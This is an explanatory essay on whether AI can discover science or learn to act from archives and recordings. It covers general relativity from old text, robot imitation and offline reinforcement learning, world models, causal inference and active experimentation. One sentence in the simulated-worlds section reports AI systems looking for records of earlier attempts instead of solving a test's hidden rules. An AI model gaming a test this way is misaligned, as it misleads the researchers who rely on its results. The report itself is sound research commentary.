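If a model trained on old text failed to reach general relativity, the first explanation to consider would be its small scale. Trinity Large trained on about 65 times as much text as talkie and 315 times as much as TypewriterLM, which were both trained on old text. The old text is also full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, although simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

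Developers could get more out of the text they have. TypewriterLM made only 2.6 passes over its text, and Chai and Xiong's measurements suggest that a few more would have helped. But even if q0's multiplier of 12.9 held for this much text, 54 billion tokens would be worth about 700 billion, or 4% of what Trinity Large used. Better scanning and text in more languages probably matter at least as much.

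Talkie and TypewriterLM learned mainly from English, but Einstein published in German, and most of the work on the mathematics of curved spaces, which he needed, was in German, French or Italian. An English archive from 1911 could therefore lack essential material already published in other languages.

A complete archive from 1911, on the other hand, might contain too much for a fair test. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and the equivalence principle in 1907. The equivalence principle is the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally, so a person in a closed box can't tell whether the box is resting on Earth or accelerating through space. A model trained on the archive could read about both. It would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time and find the right equations, which took Einstein until November 1915. A 1906 cutoff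 would be a much harder test, because the model would also have to think of the equivalence principle, which was Einstein's starting point.

The prompt can give away even more. Asking a model what someone inside a falling lift would feel points it to Einstein's central idea, and the person writing the prompt knows to ask this only because Einstein did. A fairer prompt would ask how to reconcile gravity with special relativity. Other physicists were already working on that question, according to *Book Review* (2008), a review of the multi-volume history *The Genesis of General Relativity*.

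Hindsight can also affect how people judge the answers. If a model writes 10,000 theories and a physicist picks out the one that resembles general relativity, much of the success comes from the physicist already knowing the right answer. The model should have to choose its own best theory and give reasons that someone in 1911 could have checked. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because almost no physicist alive in 1911 discovered general relativity.

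A model that succeeded would have got more out of existing results, but it would still have depended on the experiments that produced them. Einstein's theories also drew on observations that other people had already made. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 looked for the effect of the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how the physicist Hendrik Lorentz explained this by proposing that objects shrink in the direction they move. So both the result and an explanation that kept the old theory were on record before Einstein proposed a new one.

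Simulated worlds avoid some of these problems. Researchers can choose the laws of a simulation, so no book contains the answer, and they can repeat the test as often as they like. Zhang (2026) takes this approach in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* to distinguish reasoning from remembered problem patterns. Leakage is still possible. The British research agency ARIA (2026) built simulated worlds with hidden rules for AI systems to discover, and found that the systems sometimes looked for records of earlier attempts instead of working out the rules. A simulated world may also be much simpler than the real one, and its designer has already decided what counts as a discovery.

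### Whether language models lack the right kind of inference

Some researchers doubt that a large model would succeed even with a perfect archive. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, compares models to excellent students. He was one himself, but as a doctoral researcher he found that being good at answering questions did not help him challenge what the books said.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that language models are good at deduction and induction but structurally incapable of the abduction that scientific invention needs. The philosopher Charles Peirce distinguished these three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If rain wets the street and it is raining, then the street is wet. Induction finds the rule from many cases. Abduction starts from a surprising result, such as a wet street under a clear sky, and proposes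 an explanation, such as a burst pipe.

General relativity is Zahavy's main example because there was so little error for a learner to correct. In Newton's physics, the force of gravity on an object is m_g × g, where m_g is its gravitational mass and g is the strength of gravity. The object's resistance to acceleration depends on its inertial mass, m_i. Its acceleration is therefore

a = (m_g / m_i) × g

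All objects fall equally fast if their gravitational and inertial masses are equal, and experiments had shown that they were to about one part in a billion. The one known failure of Newton's theory was that Mercury's orbit drifted about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more per century than predicted. Astronomers attributed the difference to an undiscovered planet. A program that adjusted its theory only to reduce prediction errors would have had almost no errors to correct, and adding a planet would have been the simplest fix.

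Einstein imagined that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. Zahavy argues that this idea came from simulating a physical experience, not from manipulating words, and that AI would need a world model, a learned simulator in which it can try things such as cutting a lift's cable. Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. It might even have done so faster than Einstein. In 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations didn't match Newton's when gravity is weak. This mistake delayed them by two years.

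The best reply is that the existing literature already contained the crucial clue. Newton's theory gives no reason why gravitational and inertial mass should be equal, so their equality to one part in a billion is a remarkable coincidence. It causes no prediction error, but a reader looking for unexplained coincidences could have found it in any physics textbook of the time. AI developers don't have to reward only lower prediction error. They can also ask a model to look for coincidences and contradictions, and Zahavy agrees that a model might notice the conflict between Newton's mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism.

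Language models' success on ARC-AGI puzzles is also evidence against the claim that they can't do abduction at all. Zahavy himself says these puzzles require an abductive leap, because they give too few examples for statistics and don't state the rules. Zahavy's remaining objection is that the puzzles don't involve physical sensation. Sensation may be important, but the evidence for this is mainly Einstein's account of how he thought, and another mind might reach the same principle in a different way.

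Tests of whether models can rediscover known results give some support to a weaker version of the claim. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restated known discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms. Models solved over 70% of the team's research problems, usually by a different method from the published one, but failed when the solution required an analogy from a distant field. Developing general relativity required such a connection, between falling objects and the geometry of curved surfaces.

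Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, examine AI's contributions to physics and divide discoveries into new predictions or devices (Category A), new equations or laws (Category B), and new principles or mathematical frameworks (Category C). Human physics moved, roughly, from predicting eclipses to Kepler's equations for planetary orbits and then to theories such as Newton's. AI has moved in the opposite direction, from early programs that searched data for explicit equations to today's best-known systems, such as AlphaFold for protein structures and GraphCast for weather, which predict very accurately without producing explicit laws. According to Shalyt and colleagues, no AI had made a Category C discovery by July 2026.

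They think AI can be creative. They point to an OpenAI model that disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős by combining techniques from two fields of mathematics, and to Anthropic's Fable, which found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. New ideas are easy to produce, they argue, and the difficulty lies in judging which ones are worth years of work. The best physicists have a feeling for this but rarely write it down, so the archive contains little scientific judgement for models to learn from. Training may also push models towards the consensus, but revolutionary ideas look wrong to most experts at first.

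Shalyt and colleagues also think the great theories began from abstract principles such as symmetry, with the evidence coming later. Smolin (2015), in *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity*, argues that Einstein was guided by physical insights, which came from wanting a coherent account of nature, and not by beautiful mathematics. This disagreement affects what developers should build, because Shalyt and colleagues favour giving models algebra software for proposing temporary axioms, deriving the consequences and discarding whatever fails. If Smolin is right, such a system could produce many elegant theories without the insight needed to choose among them.

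The historical trend is weak evidence about what AI can do, as Shalyt and colleagues partly concede. They attribute the trend to human incentives, since developers get quick rewards for accurate predictions and have put less effort into systems that look for principles. Some subjects may also have no simple theory. If AI could rediscover old theories and find the laws of invented worlds but still produced no new physics, Shalyt and colleagues would suspect that the remaining theories are too complex or too hard to test.

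AI may also be able to learn scientific judgement from the published record. Physicists seldom explain why they chose a problem, but the literature shows which problems they chose and what came of them decades later. A developer could train a model with a 1950 data cutoff to predict which lines of work would matter by 1980. The training would be biased, though, because scientists rarely publish the ideas they gave up on.

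## Learning to act from recordings alone

An action affects what the actor has to deal with next, unlike an election forecast, which has no effect on the next question the forecaster has to answer. A robot that grips a cup off-centre has to carry a tilted cup, and if nobody in its training recordings carried one, it has no example to follow.

A system can still learn to act from recordings without interacting with the world. It can copy what people did in the recordings, use the recorded results to favour the actions that worked, or learn a simulator from the recordings and practise inside it.

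### Copying recorded behaviour

Behavioural cloning, the simplest method, works much like language-model pretraining. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes how companies collect the training examples. A person steers a robot through a task, such as folding a shirt, while a computer records the camera images and the robot's state. The model is trained to predict, from the images and state at one moment, the movement the person made the robot do next, for example as a set of joint angles. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action from the current camera and sensor readings.

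These recordings are expensive, since each one requires a robot and an operator. The operator often can't feel what the robot is touching, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training. Robotics also has no public stock of data comparable to the text on the web.

Another limitation is that a policy that only copies can't do better than the demonstrations. It may do much worse, because its own mistakes put it in situations the demonstrator never got into.

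### Why small errors grow

In pretraining, a language model always sees the true next word, whatever it predicted. A robot gets no such help. Suppose a task takes H steps, and in the situations the demonstrator encountered, the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it somewhere the recordings don't cover, and it fails at every step from then on. The probability that the first mistake happens at step t is

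ε(1 − ε)^(t−1)

and that mistake costs H − t + 1 steps. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the policy has about a 10% chance of making a mistake at some point, and the mistake costs about 50 steps on average, so the expected cost is about 5 steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the standard bound, which ignores constant factors, as

min(H, εH²)

Here εH² is 0.001 × 10,000, or 10. If the task were twice as long, the bound would be 40, because the policy would have twice as many chances to make a mistake and could lose twice as much from each one.

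A learner can do much better if someone corrects it in the situations it reaches by itself. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a method called DAgger, in which the policy acts, an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the policy also trains on those answers. It therefore learns to recover from its mistakes. If each mistake then loses only about one step, the expected number of lost steps is of order εH, or 0.1, a hundred times lower than the bound for plain copying.

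That improvement depends on the mistakes being recoverable. If a robot smashes the glass it was supposed to pick up, an expert can't show it how to recover. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions about the task, no algorithm can avoid the H² growth, even one that acts for itself and consults the expert as it goes.

### Favouring the actions that worked

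Offline reinforcement learning uses recordings that show how each attempt turned out, and aims for a policy better than the behaviour it learned from. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, used it to train a robot model at the American company Physical Intelligence, starting with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. The method has three steps:

1. Train a value function, a network that looks at the camera images and the instruction and estimates how many steps remain until the task is done. Each successful recording supplies the right answer for every moment in it, and failed attempts count as very long ones.
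2. Use the value function to calculate each action's advantage, meaning how much better things went after it than expected.
3. Train the policy to predict the recorded actions, as in copying, but with a label in its input that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. When the robot is working, the label is always positive.

Suppose the value function estimates that a robot folding a shirt has 40 steps to go. Ten steps later, the estimate is 25. The robot made 15 steps' worth of progress in 10, so the advantage is +5. If it had instead dropped the shirt and the estimate had risen to 50, the advantage would be 40 − 10 − 50 = −20. The policy trains on both episodes, and the advantage labels distinguish the good actions from the bad ones. The policy can therefore learn a good start from one recording and a good finish from another, even if both attempts were mediocre overall.

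The method becomes unreliable when the policy differs greatly from the recorded behavior, because the estimated value of an action that nobody took is only a guess. If a program compares 20 untried actions that are all equally bad, its estimates will be too high for some and too low for others, and it will choose the one it overrates most. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it would try that action, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but it can't make that correction from recordings alone.

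Offline methods therefore hold the policy close to the recorded behaviour. One standard way is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from the recordings. The best policy under that penalty is

new probability of an action ∝ recorded probability × exp(advantage / β)

where β sets how heavy the penalty is. Say operators picked up a shirt by the collar 90% of the time and by the sleeve 10% of the time, and the sleeve has an advantage of 2 while the collar has 0. With β at 1, the new policy uses the sleeve 45% of the time, and with β at 0.5, 86%. A grip that no operator ever used has a recorded probability of zero, so it stays at zero however good its estimate looks. Conservative Q-Learning, one of the offline methods covered in *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), takes a different route and deliberately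 lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions.

The cost of this caution is that the policy will also pass over an excellent action that nobody happened to try.

### Practising inside a learned simulator

A learner that knows how the world responds to every action can work out where its own mistakes would lead. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) shows that the error from imitation can then grow more slowly than the square of the task's length. Recordings don't include that knowledge, but a system can try to learn it from them by building a world model, which predicts what follows from an action.

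The clearest test so far is Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. It learned the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recordings of hired players, which contain the picture on the screen, every key press and mouse movement, and a log of events such as crafting a tool. The training had three phases:

1. One network learned to compress each video frame into a short description, and another learned to predict the next description from the previous ones and the player's actions. Together they form the world model.
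2. The researchers extended the world model so that it also predicted what a player with a given task, such as mining iron ore, would do next, and whether the task had succeeded. This produced a policy that copies the players and a reward model that can score new attempts.
3. The policy practised in the simulator. Each attempt began from a recorded situation. The policy chose actions, the world model predicted what would appear on the screen, and the reward model scored the result. Reinforcement learning then made actions that turned out better than expected more likely.

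The third phase penalized the policy for departing from the copying policy, for much the same reason as other offline methods do. A world model is least reliable in situations unlike the recordings it learned from, and without the penalty a policy could learn behavior that works only because the model is wrong.

Dreamer 4 never played the real game during training. Hafner and colleagues then tested it in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new random world and starting with nothing. The goal was to get a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The player must first collect wood for a wooden pickaxe, use that to mine stone for a stone pickaxe, and use that to mine iron for an iron pickaxe. For three of these milestones, the table gives the percentage of games in which each method got that far.

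| Method | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, an OpenAI system that copied 270,000 hours of web video | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying, starting from random weights | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Copying, starting from Google's Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Copying, starting from the world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 differs from the copying policy that started from the same world model in its imagined practice. This practice made almost no difference to the success rate for stone pickaxes but raised the rate for iron ones from 16.9% to 29.0%. It also cut the time that successful games took to reach the iron pickaxe from about 17 minutes to 13. These improvements are better evidence for the method than the diamonds, which Dreamer 4 found in only seven games.

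The system also had some help with planning during the tests. The researchers' software gave it a fixed sequence of 25 tasks, from collecting logs to mining diamonds, so it did not have to work out that an iron pickaxe requires a furnace.

The simulator's flaws probably explain some of the failures. People playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 of 16 in the best earlier Minecraft simulator. But its memory covered only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. Both are serious problems in a task that takes 20 minutes and depends on what the player is carrying.

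The recordings of actions mattered less than the video. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the world model on all the video but varied how many hours came with the recorded key presses and mouse movements. They scored how well each version predicted the effects of actions, on a scale from 0% for a model with no recorded actions to 100% for one with all 2,541 hours. With 100 hours of actions, the model scored 85% on pixel accuracy and 100% on visual structure. With 10 hours, it scored 53% and 75%. Another model was given actions only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape. It scored 76% and 80% on the same two measures in two other regions, one full of lava and the other of black towers, which it had seen only in video without recorded actions.

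That is encouraging for robotics, because the web has many videos of people doing things but hardly any records of the corresponding muscle or motor commands. But the experiment only measured the simulator's predictions, not how well a policy trained inside it would play.

Learning from recordings did not reduce the total amount of play the system needed. VPT eventually obtained diamonds, after 194,000 hours of playing the game itself. Dreamer 3, the previous system in the series, needed no human recordings. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every copy of it found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Dreamer 3 had an easier version of the problem, because it was given a readout of its inventory and could craft items with single commands. But Dreamer 4 did not have to play the game itself, which matters most when the learner is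 a real machine that can break things.

### What some interaction adds

When a system can choose its own actions, it may need very little experience. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) introduced a system of the same name that learns simple video games from 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play. Before each move, it uses a learned model to simulate several candidate actions and spends most of its computation on the most promising ones. It also goes back over old experience with its latest model to get better training targets. Knoche reports that the system had a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 across a set of Atari games, on a scale where a human player scores 1. A few very high scores pull up the mean. The system did badly in some games where rewards are rare and a player has to explore for a long time to find one.

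These games are much simpler than Minecraft, so comparing two hours with 2,541 does not measure the value of interaction. But interaction has a clear advantage because it lets the system see the results of its own mistakes. The system can also test whether an action causes what usually follows it, which recordings may leave unclear. *OnlineWM* (2026) describes a world model that keeps training on new interactions chosen for this purpose, and reports that it responds to actions more accurately than world models trained only on fixed data.

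By October 2026, AI had gone beyond collecting diamonds and beaten Minecraft. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, put four copies of a general-purpose Google model into a new world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents did so in just over 27 hours, for about $520 at Google's introductory prices. They had no special training for Minecraft, but they played through an easier interface than Dreamer 4 did. They wrote short programs with commands for actions such as walking to a place or digging up a block, and got text back, so they never had to interpret a picture or move a mouse.

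The agents died 605 times. After a setback, they often wrote a rule in notes that all four could read, such as never to wait on the platform where players arrive to fight the dragon. They presumably already knew a good deal from text about Minecraft, since nobody told them how to reach the dragon. Guides for players explain that crystals on top of nearby pillars heal the dragon, yet the agents took about 21 hours to act on this. So written knowledge may have given them most of the plan, but they still needed trial and error to carry it out.

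### Robots in 2026

Robot developers increasingly start with videos of people. In Harvard's *New kind of AI model gives robots a visual imagination*, Yilun Du, whose team trained a robot model on internet video, says this is because language contains little direct information about how the physical world behaves. Runway's *Praxis-1* presents a robot controller that the video company built from its video models.

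The largest such effort is DYNA-2, a model that Dyna Robotics (2026) pretrained on over a million hours of first-person video of people, with no robot data. Developers then adapt it to a particular robot with a few hours of further training. In one case, 13 minutes of data were enough for a pair of robot hands to twist open a bottle cap. On high-precision manufacturing tasks, pretraining on more video raised the success rate from 20% to 80–90%. The company was reporting on its own product, but the comparison is useful because only the amount of video changed, not the robot data used afterwards.

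*VioLA* (2026) needed much less data. It used 781 hours of recordings, 93% of them of people and the rest, about 55 hours, of robots. The method converts both kinds of recording into the same kind of target, so the robot can learn what to do directly from a person's movements. A humanoid robot then walked and handled objects in a place it had not seen before, without extra training for the task.

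Recordings can also include the results of earlier practice. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes Physical Intelligence's later model, which was trained on demonstrations, human video, web data and attempts by the company's earlier robots, including failures. A model that simply copied this mixture would average good and bad ways of doing a task, so the researchers labelled each episode with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When they use the model, they ask it for a fast, high-quality attempt without mistakes. It operated an espresso machine as well as specialised models that had practised with reinforcement learning. It also folded T-shirts on a type of robot for which it had no laundry recordings, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts to fold one with that robot.

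The model did this without practising the task. But part of its skill came from robots that had practised, so real interaction still contributed. The company can train other robots on recordings of that practice instead of repeating it for every new machine.

Most robots still need some practice or new data before they are reliable enough to use. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* that general-purpose robot models typically require an adaptation phase. For example, after the offline training described above, Amin and colleagues gave their model demonstrations of one task, then let it try the task on a real robot, with experts taking over when it was about to fail. They then retrained it on all the data collected so far. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding varied laundry,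 this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One round of practice was often enough for a significant improvement. The final system made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, reduced the human part of this work. They trained a world model and a value function on human video, then adapted both using the robot's own attempts. After each recoverable failure, they used the models to generate and rank corrective actions, and added the best ones to the training data. The success rate across seven real-world tasks rose from 40% to 81% without human intervention. The method resembles DAgger with a learned model in place of the expert.

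Practice on one task may also help with others. Korniak and colleagues let a robot model practise many tasks at once, and it improved on tasks it had not practised. The improvement grew with the number and variety of training tasks. It was larger when the model learned to estimate the value of each action than when it only copied its successful attempts. If this holds outside the experiments, companies could spread the cost of practice over many jobs.

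For now, companies mostly pay to adapt robots to each job. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a service through which other companies upload recordings from their own robots and adapt its models to their work (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Customers watch how the real robot fails, decide what to record next, and train again (Nakamura, *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*, 2026). If a laundry robot keeps failing to grip clothes, for instance, they might add demonstrations of gripping. Customers still have to connect and adjust the robot, test it on site and deal with its failures.

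### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have had far more real practice than any robot arm, and they also rely heavily on simulation. Knoche reports that Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised system. Waymo trains its driving software on billions of simulated miles. Its simulator is based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, and generates what the car's cameras and laser sensors would detect. Tesla trains its software in a world model it built from video recorded by customers' cars.

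Both companies thus use something like Dreamer 4's method, but their own cars keep supplying new recordings, whereas Dreamer 4 had no way to fill gaps in its 2,541 hours. A car that meets an unusual roadworks layout can send back video of it, and the developers can then simulate many variations of that layout.

These mileages don't show how little driving would be enough, partly because the software has to fit on a computer in the car. Knoche calculates that Tesla's current hardware, with 16 gigabytes of memory, has room for at most about 32 billion weights at four bits each, before counting anything else it has to store. The simulator can be much larger because it runs in a data centre. If a bigger driving model would need fewer miles, as larger language models need less text, then some of those billions of miles are needed only because the car's computer is small.

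## What recordings cannot determine

Companies with cars on the road can collect data their recordings lack, but a learner that has only an archive can't. However capable it is, it can't answer some questions because the records would look the same whichever answer was true. Other questions can be answered from the records but are hard to work out, and a better learner or more computing power can help with those.

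### Cause and correlation

Suppose a control panel has two lamps, and a log records whether each was on at every minute of the day. Both are on half the time and both are off the other half. Two kinds of wiring could produce this same log. A hidden switch that flips at random may control both lamps, or it may control only the first, with a light sensor that turns on the second whenever the first is lit.

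| | Hidden switch controls both lamps | First lamp turns on the second |
|---|---|---|
| Log shows both on | 50% | 50% |
| Log shows both off | 50% | 50% |
| Second lamp is on after someone forces the first on | 50% | 100% |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl popularised a notation for the difference. If X is the first lamp and Y the second, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the probability that the second is on when somebody sees that the first is on, which is 1 with either wiring. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the probability that the second is on when somebody forces the first on, which is 0.5 with the hidden switch and 1 with the sensor.

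More data doesn't help, because a learner chooses between hypotheses by comparing how probable each makes the records, and the two wirings give every possible log exactly the same probability. Someone who starts out thinking they are equally likely should still think so after a billion entries. Ten experiments would practically settle it. If the second lamp stayed dark even once, there could be no working sensor. If it was lit all ten times, the hidden switch would have had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing that result.

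In the hospital example, an analyst could correct for how ill each patient was if the records included it. Here nobody recorded the switch, so the learner needs another source of information.

One source of causal evidence in existing data is a natural experiment, in which chance or an outside event sets a variable much as an experimenter would. Suppose a popular school fills its places by lottery, 60% of the winners attend, and 10% of the losers get in later. If 70% of winners and 65% of losers go on to university, winning raised attendance at the school by 50 percentage points and university entry by 5. Attending the school therefore raises the chance of university by 5/50, or 10 percentage points, for pupils whose attendance depended on the lottery. This assumes that winning affects university entry only through attendance at the school, which the records can't confirm.

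Assumptions about mechanism can also help. For example, one variable might be the roll of a die, and the other that roll plus 0 or 1, depending on a coin toss. A learner that sees only the pairs of numbers can work out which variable is the cause if it assumes that the random part doesn't depend on the cause. Every roll leads to two equally likely totals, which fits the assumption. If the total were the cause, the random part would depend on it, because a total of 4 could go with a roll of 3 or 4, but a total of 1 only with a roll of 1. This method fails with the lamps because their records contain no such randomness.

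An archive may also contain records of other people's experiments. Pearl has argued that a system that only fits observed data can't get beyond association, whatever it optimises. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) replies that experimental results don't become mere observations when someone reads about them instead of running the experiment. The paper also tests whether a learner can pick up how to experiment from such records.

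Researchers simulated a system of five variables, A to E, with different causal links in every episode. A programmed expert set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used what it had found to make one chosen variable as large as possible. A neural network was trained only to copy recordings of this expert, in which D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in new systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It ran the experiments, used the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched shortcuts, such as repeating whichever experiment had given the highest value.

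In a version with ten variables, a cue showed which five mattered in each episode. The network learned to experiment on only those five, even when it had never seen that combination before. The team also gave the language model Chinchilla four worked examples of experiments to find out whether an object's colour, shape or texture earned a reward. In the examples, the answer was always one of the same two properties. Chinchilla could still identify the third property when it was the right answer, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

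An archive can teach a learner how to discover causes that the archive doesn't contain, as long as the learner can experiment later. Watching the variables during the test without intervening was not enough. The simulated systems were also tiny, with no feedback loops and few possible experiments, and Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies. More recent models have worked in richer settings. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) reports that models from the preceding six months were much better than earlier ones at working out the hidden rules of the agency's simulated worlds, although the improvement varied by subject.

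### Conditions nobody recorded

A cook who records a pan of water warming from 20°C to 90°C at 10 degrees a minute might predict that it will reach 140°C five minutes later. At sea level, the water boils at 100°C and gets no hotter. The cook couldn't have predicted this from the temperature readings alone, even by taking them every second instead of every minute.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely, if any rule at all could have produced the data, no learning method does better than another on average. Suppose a machine has three on/off switches, which makes eight possible settings, and the records show whether a light came on in six of them. Four rules fit all six records but disagree about the other two settings. If all four are equally likely, every learner's guess about an unrecorded setting will be right half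 the time.

Learners do better than this in practice because the world has regularities and they assume suitable ones. The most useful regularity to assume is a known law, because it links recorded conditions to unrecorded ones. Newton's laws explained the orbits of the planets, and MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out that the same formulas cover cannonballs, tides and satellite launches.

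A law that fits existing measurements can still fail on new ones. In 1915, Newton's theory of gravity fit nearly every measurement on record as well as Einstein's did, apart from the small drift in Mercury's orbit. But Einstein's theory predicted that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian estimate, and astronomers had to photograph an eclipse in 1919 to find out which was right. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) applies the same reasoning to quantum gravity. An AI might propose a better theory than people have, but that theory would still need to pass tests that nobody has yet carried out.

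The essay *Limits to Learning* goes further and argues that data, more than intelligence, limits what any mind can do. It treats the board game Go as an exception, because a program can play itself to produce practically unlimited data. This works because the rules of Go are completely known, so a computer can generate any position without observing the world. Where people know the rules only partly, a simulator built from their knowledge has the same gaps.

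### Choosing the next observation

Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a new coating cracks. It lies between 0°C and 1,000°C, and the engineer needs to know it to within about a degree. The best first test is at 500°C. If the coating cracks, the threshold is lower, and the next test should be at 250°C. If it survives, the next test should be at 750°C. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests narrow it to just under one degree.

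If the records instead contain tests at random temperatures, the learner can only place the threshold between the hottest test that the coating survived and the coolest one that cracked it. With n random tests, each of these two temperatures is on average about 1,000/n degrees from the threshold, so the learner needs about 1,000 tests to get within one degree. In general, finding a threshold to within a fraction ε of the range takes about log₂(1/ε) chosen tests or 1/ε random ones. A precision of one part in a million therefore takes about 20 chosen tests or a million random ones.

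Choosing which tests to run matters most when each one takes a lot of time or money. If an archive already has a million tests spread over the whole range, the learner can find the threshold from those, and running another ten would add almost nothing. But the archive needs many tests near the threshold, because a million tests below 300°C can't locate a threshold at 700°C.

The advantage also depends on the problem. If one setting out of 1,000 is faulty and the others give no clue to which, each test rules out only one setting, and even a perfect experimenter will need about 500 tests on average. Fewer tests can also take longer. The engineer has to run the ten tests one after another, which takes ten months if each lasts a month, whereas a laboratory with enough equipment could run 1,000 at once and finish in one month. Running 31 evenly spaced tests, then 31 more within the range those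 leave open, would give the same precision as the ten tests in two months.

The speed of research therefore depends on throughput (how many experiments people run), modelling efficiency (how much they learn from each result) and the quality of exploration (how informative the chosen experiments are). A learner restricted to an archive can improve only its modelling efficiency. For text, repeated passes, ensembles and distillation do this. Better modelling can't make ten random tests of the coating as informative as ten chosen ones, because the random tests typically leave a gap of about 180 degrees.

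Good exploration requires judgement that physicists rarely write down, often called research taste. This taste is largely specific to a field, and people usually learn more from doing research than from reading about it. An AI can partly make up for a lack of taste by comparing many more possible experiments than a person could before running one.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong law

Even when the records contain enough information to identify a law, a model can predict them well without learning it. Johannes Kepler worked out in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that shrinks with the square of the distance:

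F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would take the same step. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, totaling 20 billion tokens, and trained a model with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet. If it had already learned something like Newton's law, this should have been easy, but its predictions were poor. They ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions, and it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes no physical sense. When the predictions came from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program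 recovered Newton's law every time.

When a sun is much heavier than its planets, a planet's path doesn't depend on the planet's own mass, so its positions aren't enough to determine the size of the force. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this in their test by including two true force values from each test system in the extra training. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose paths are enough to determine both masses, and again got a meaningless formula.

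They also tested three language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data presumably covered Newton's law many times. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces. The prompt didn't say that these numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, even though the masses don't change within one solar system, so anyone who guessed that Newton's law applied could have calculated every missing value from one known value. Newer models may well do better.

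Such failures probably occur because training rewards only what helps with the next prediction. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained on moves in the board game Othello. The models nearly always predicted legal moves, but when they reconstructed the board, they often produced a wrong one that allowed the same moves as the real board.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem lay in the training, not the records. The original model had 7,000 separate tokens for each coordinate, and at the start of training it treated neighbouring positions as unrelated. Liu and colleagues gave their model continuous coordinates and added noise to its training inputs so that it would learn to correct small errors. With the last 100 positions as input, the model learned Kepler's approach. They could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly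 from its internal activity, but the force only roughly.

They then let the model see only the last two positions, which is too few to fit an ellipse but enough to apply Newton's law:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Researchers could now read the force almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. But the version that fitted ellipses predicted better over long periods, because noise affected it less. So choosing the more accurate model would have meant choosing the one without the force law.

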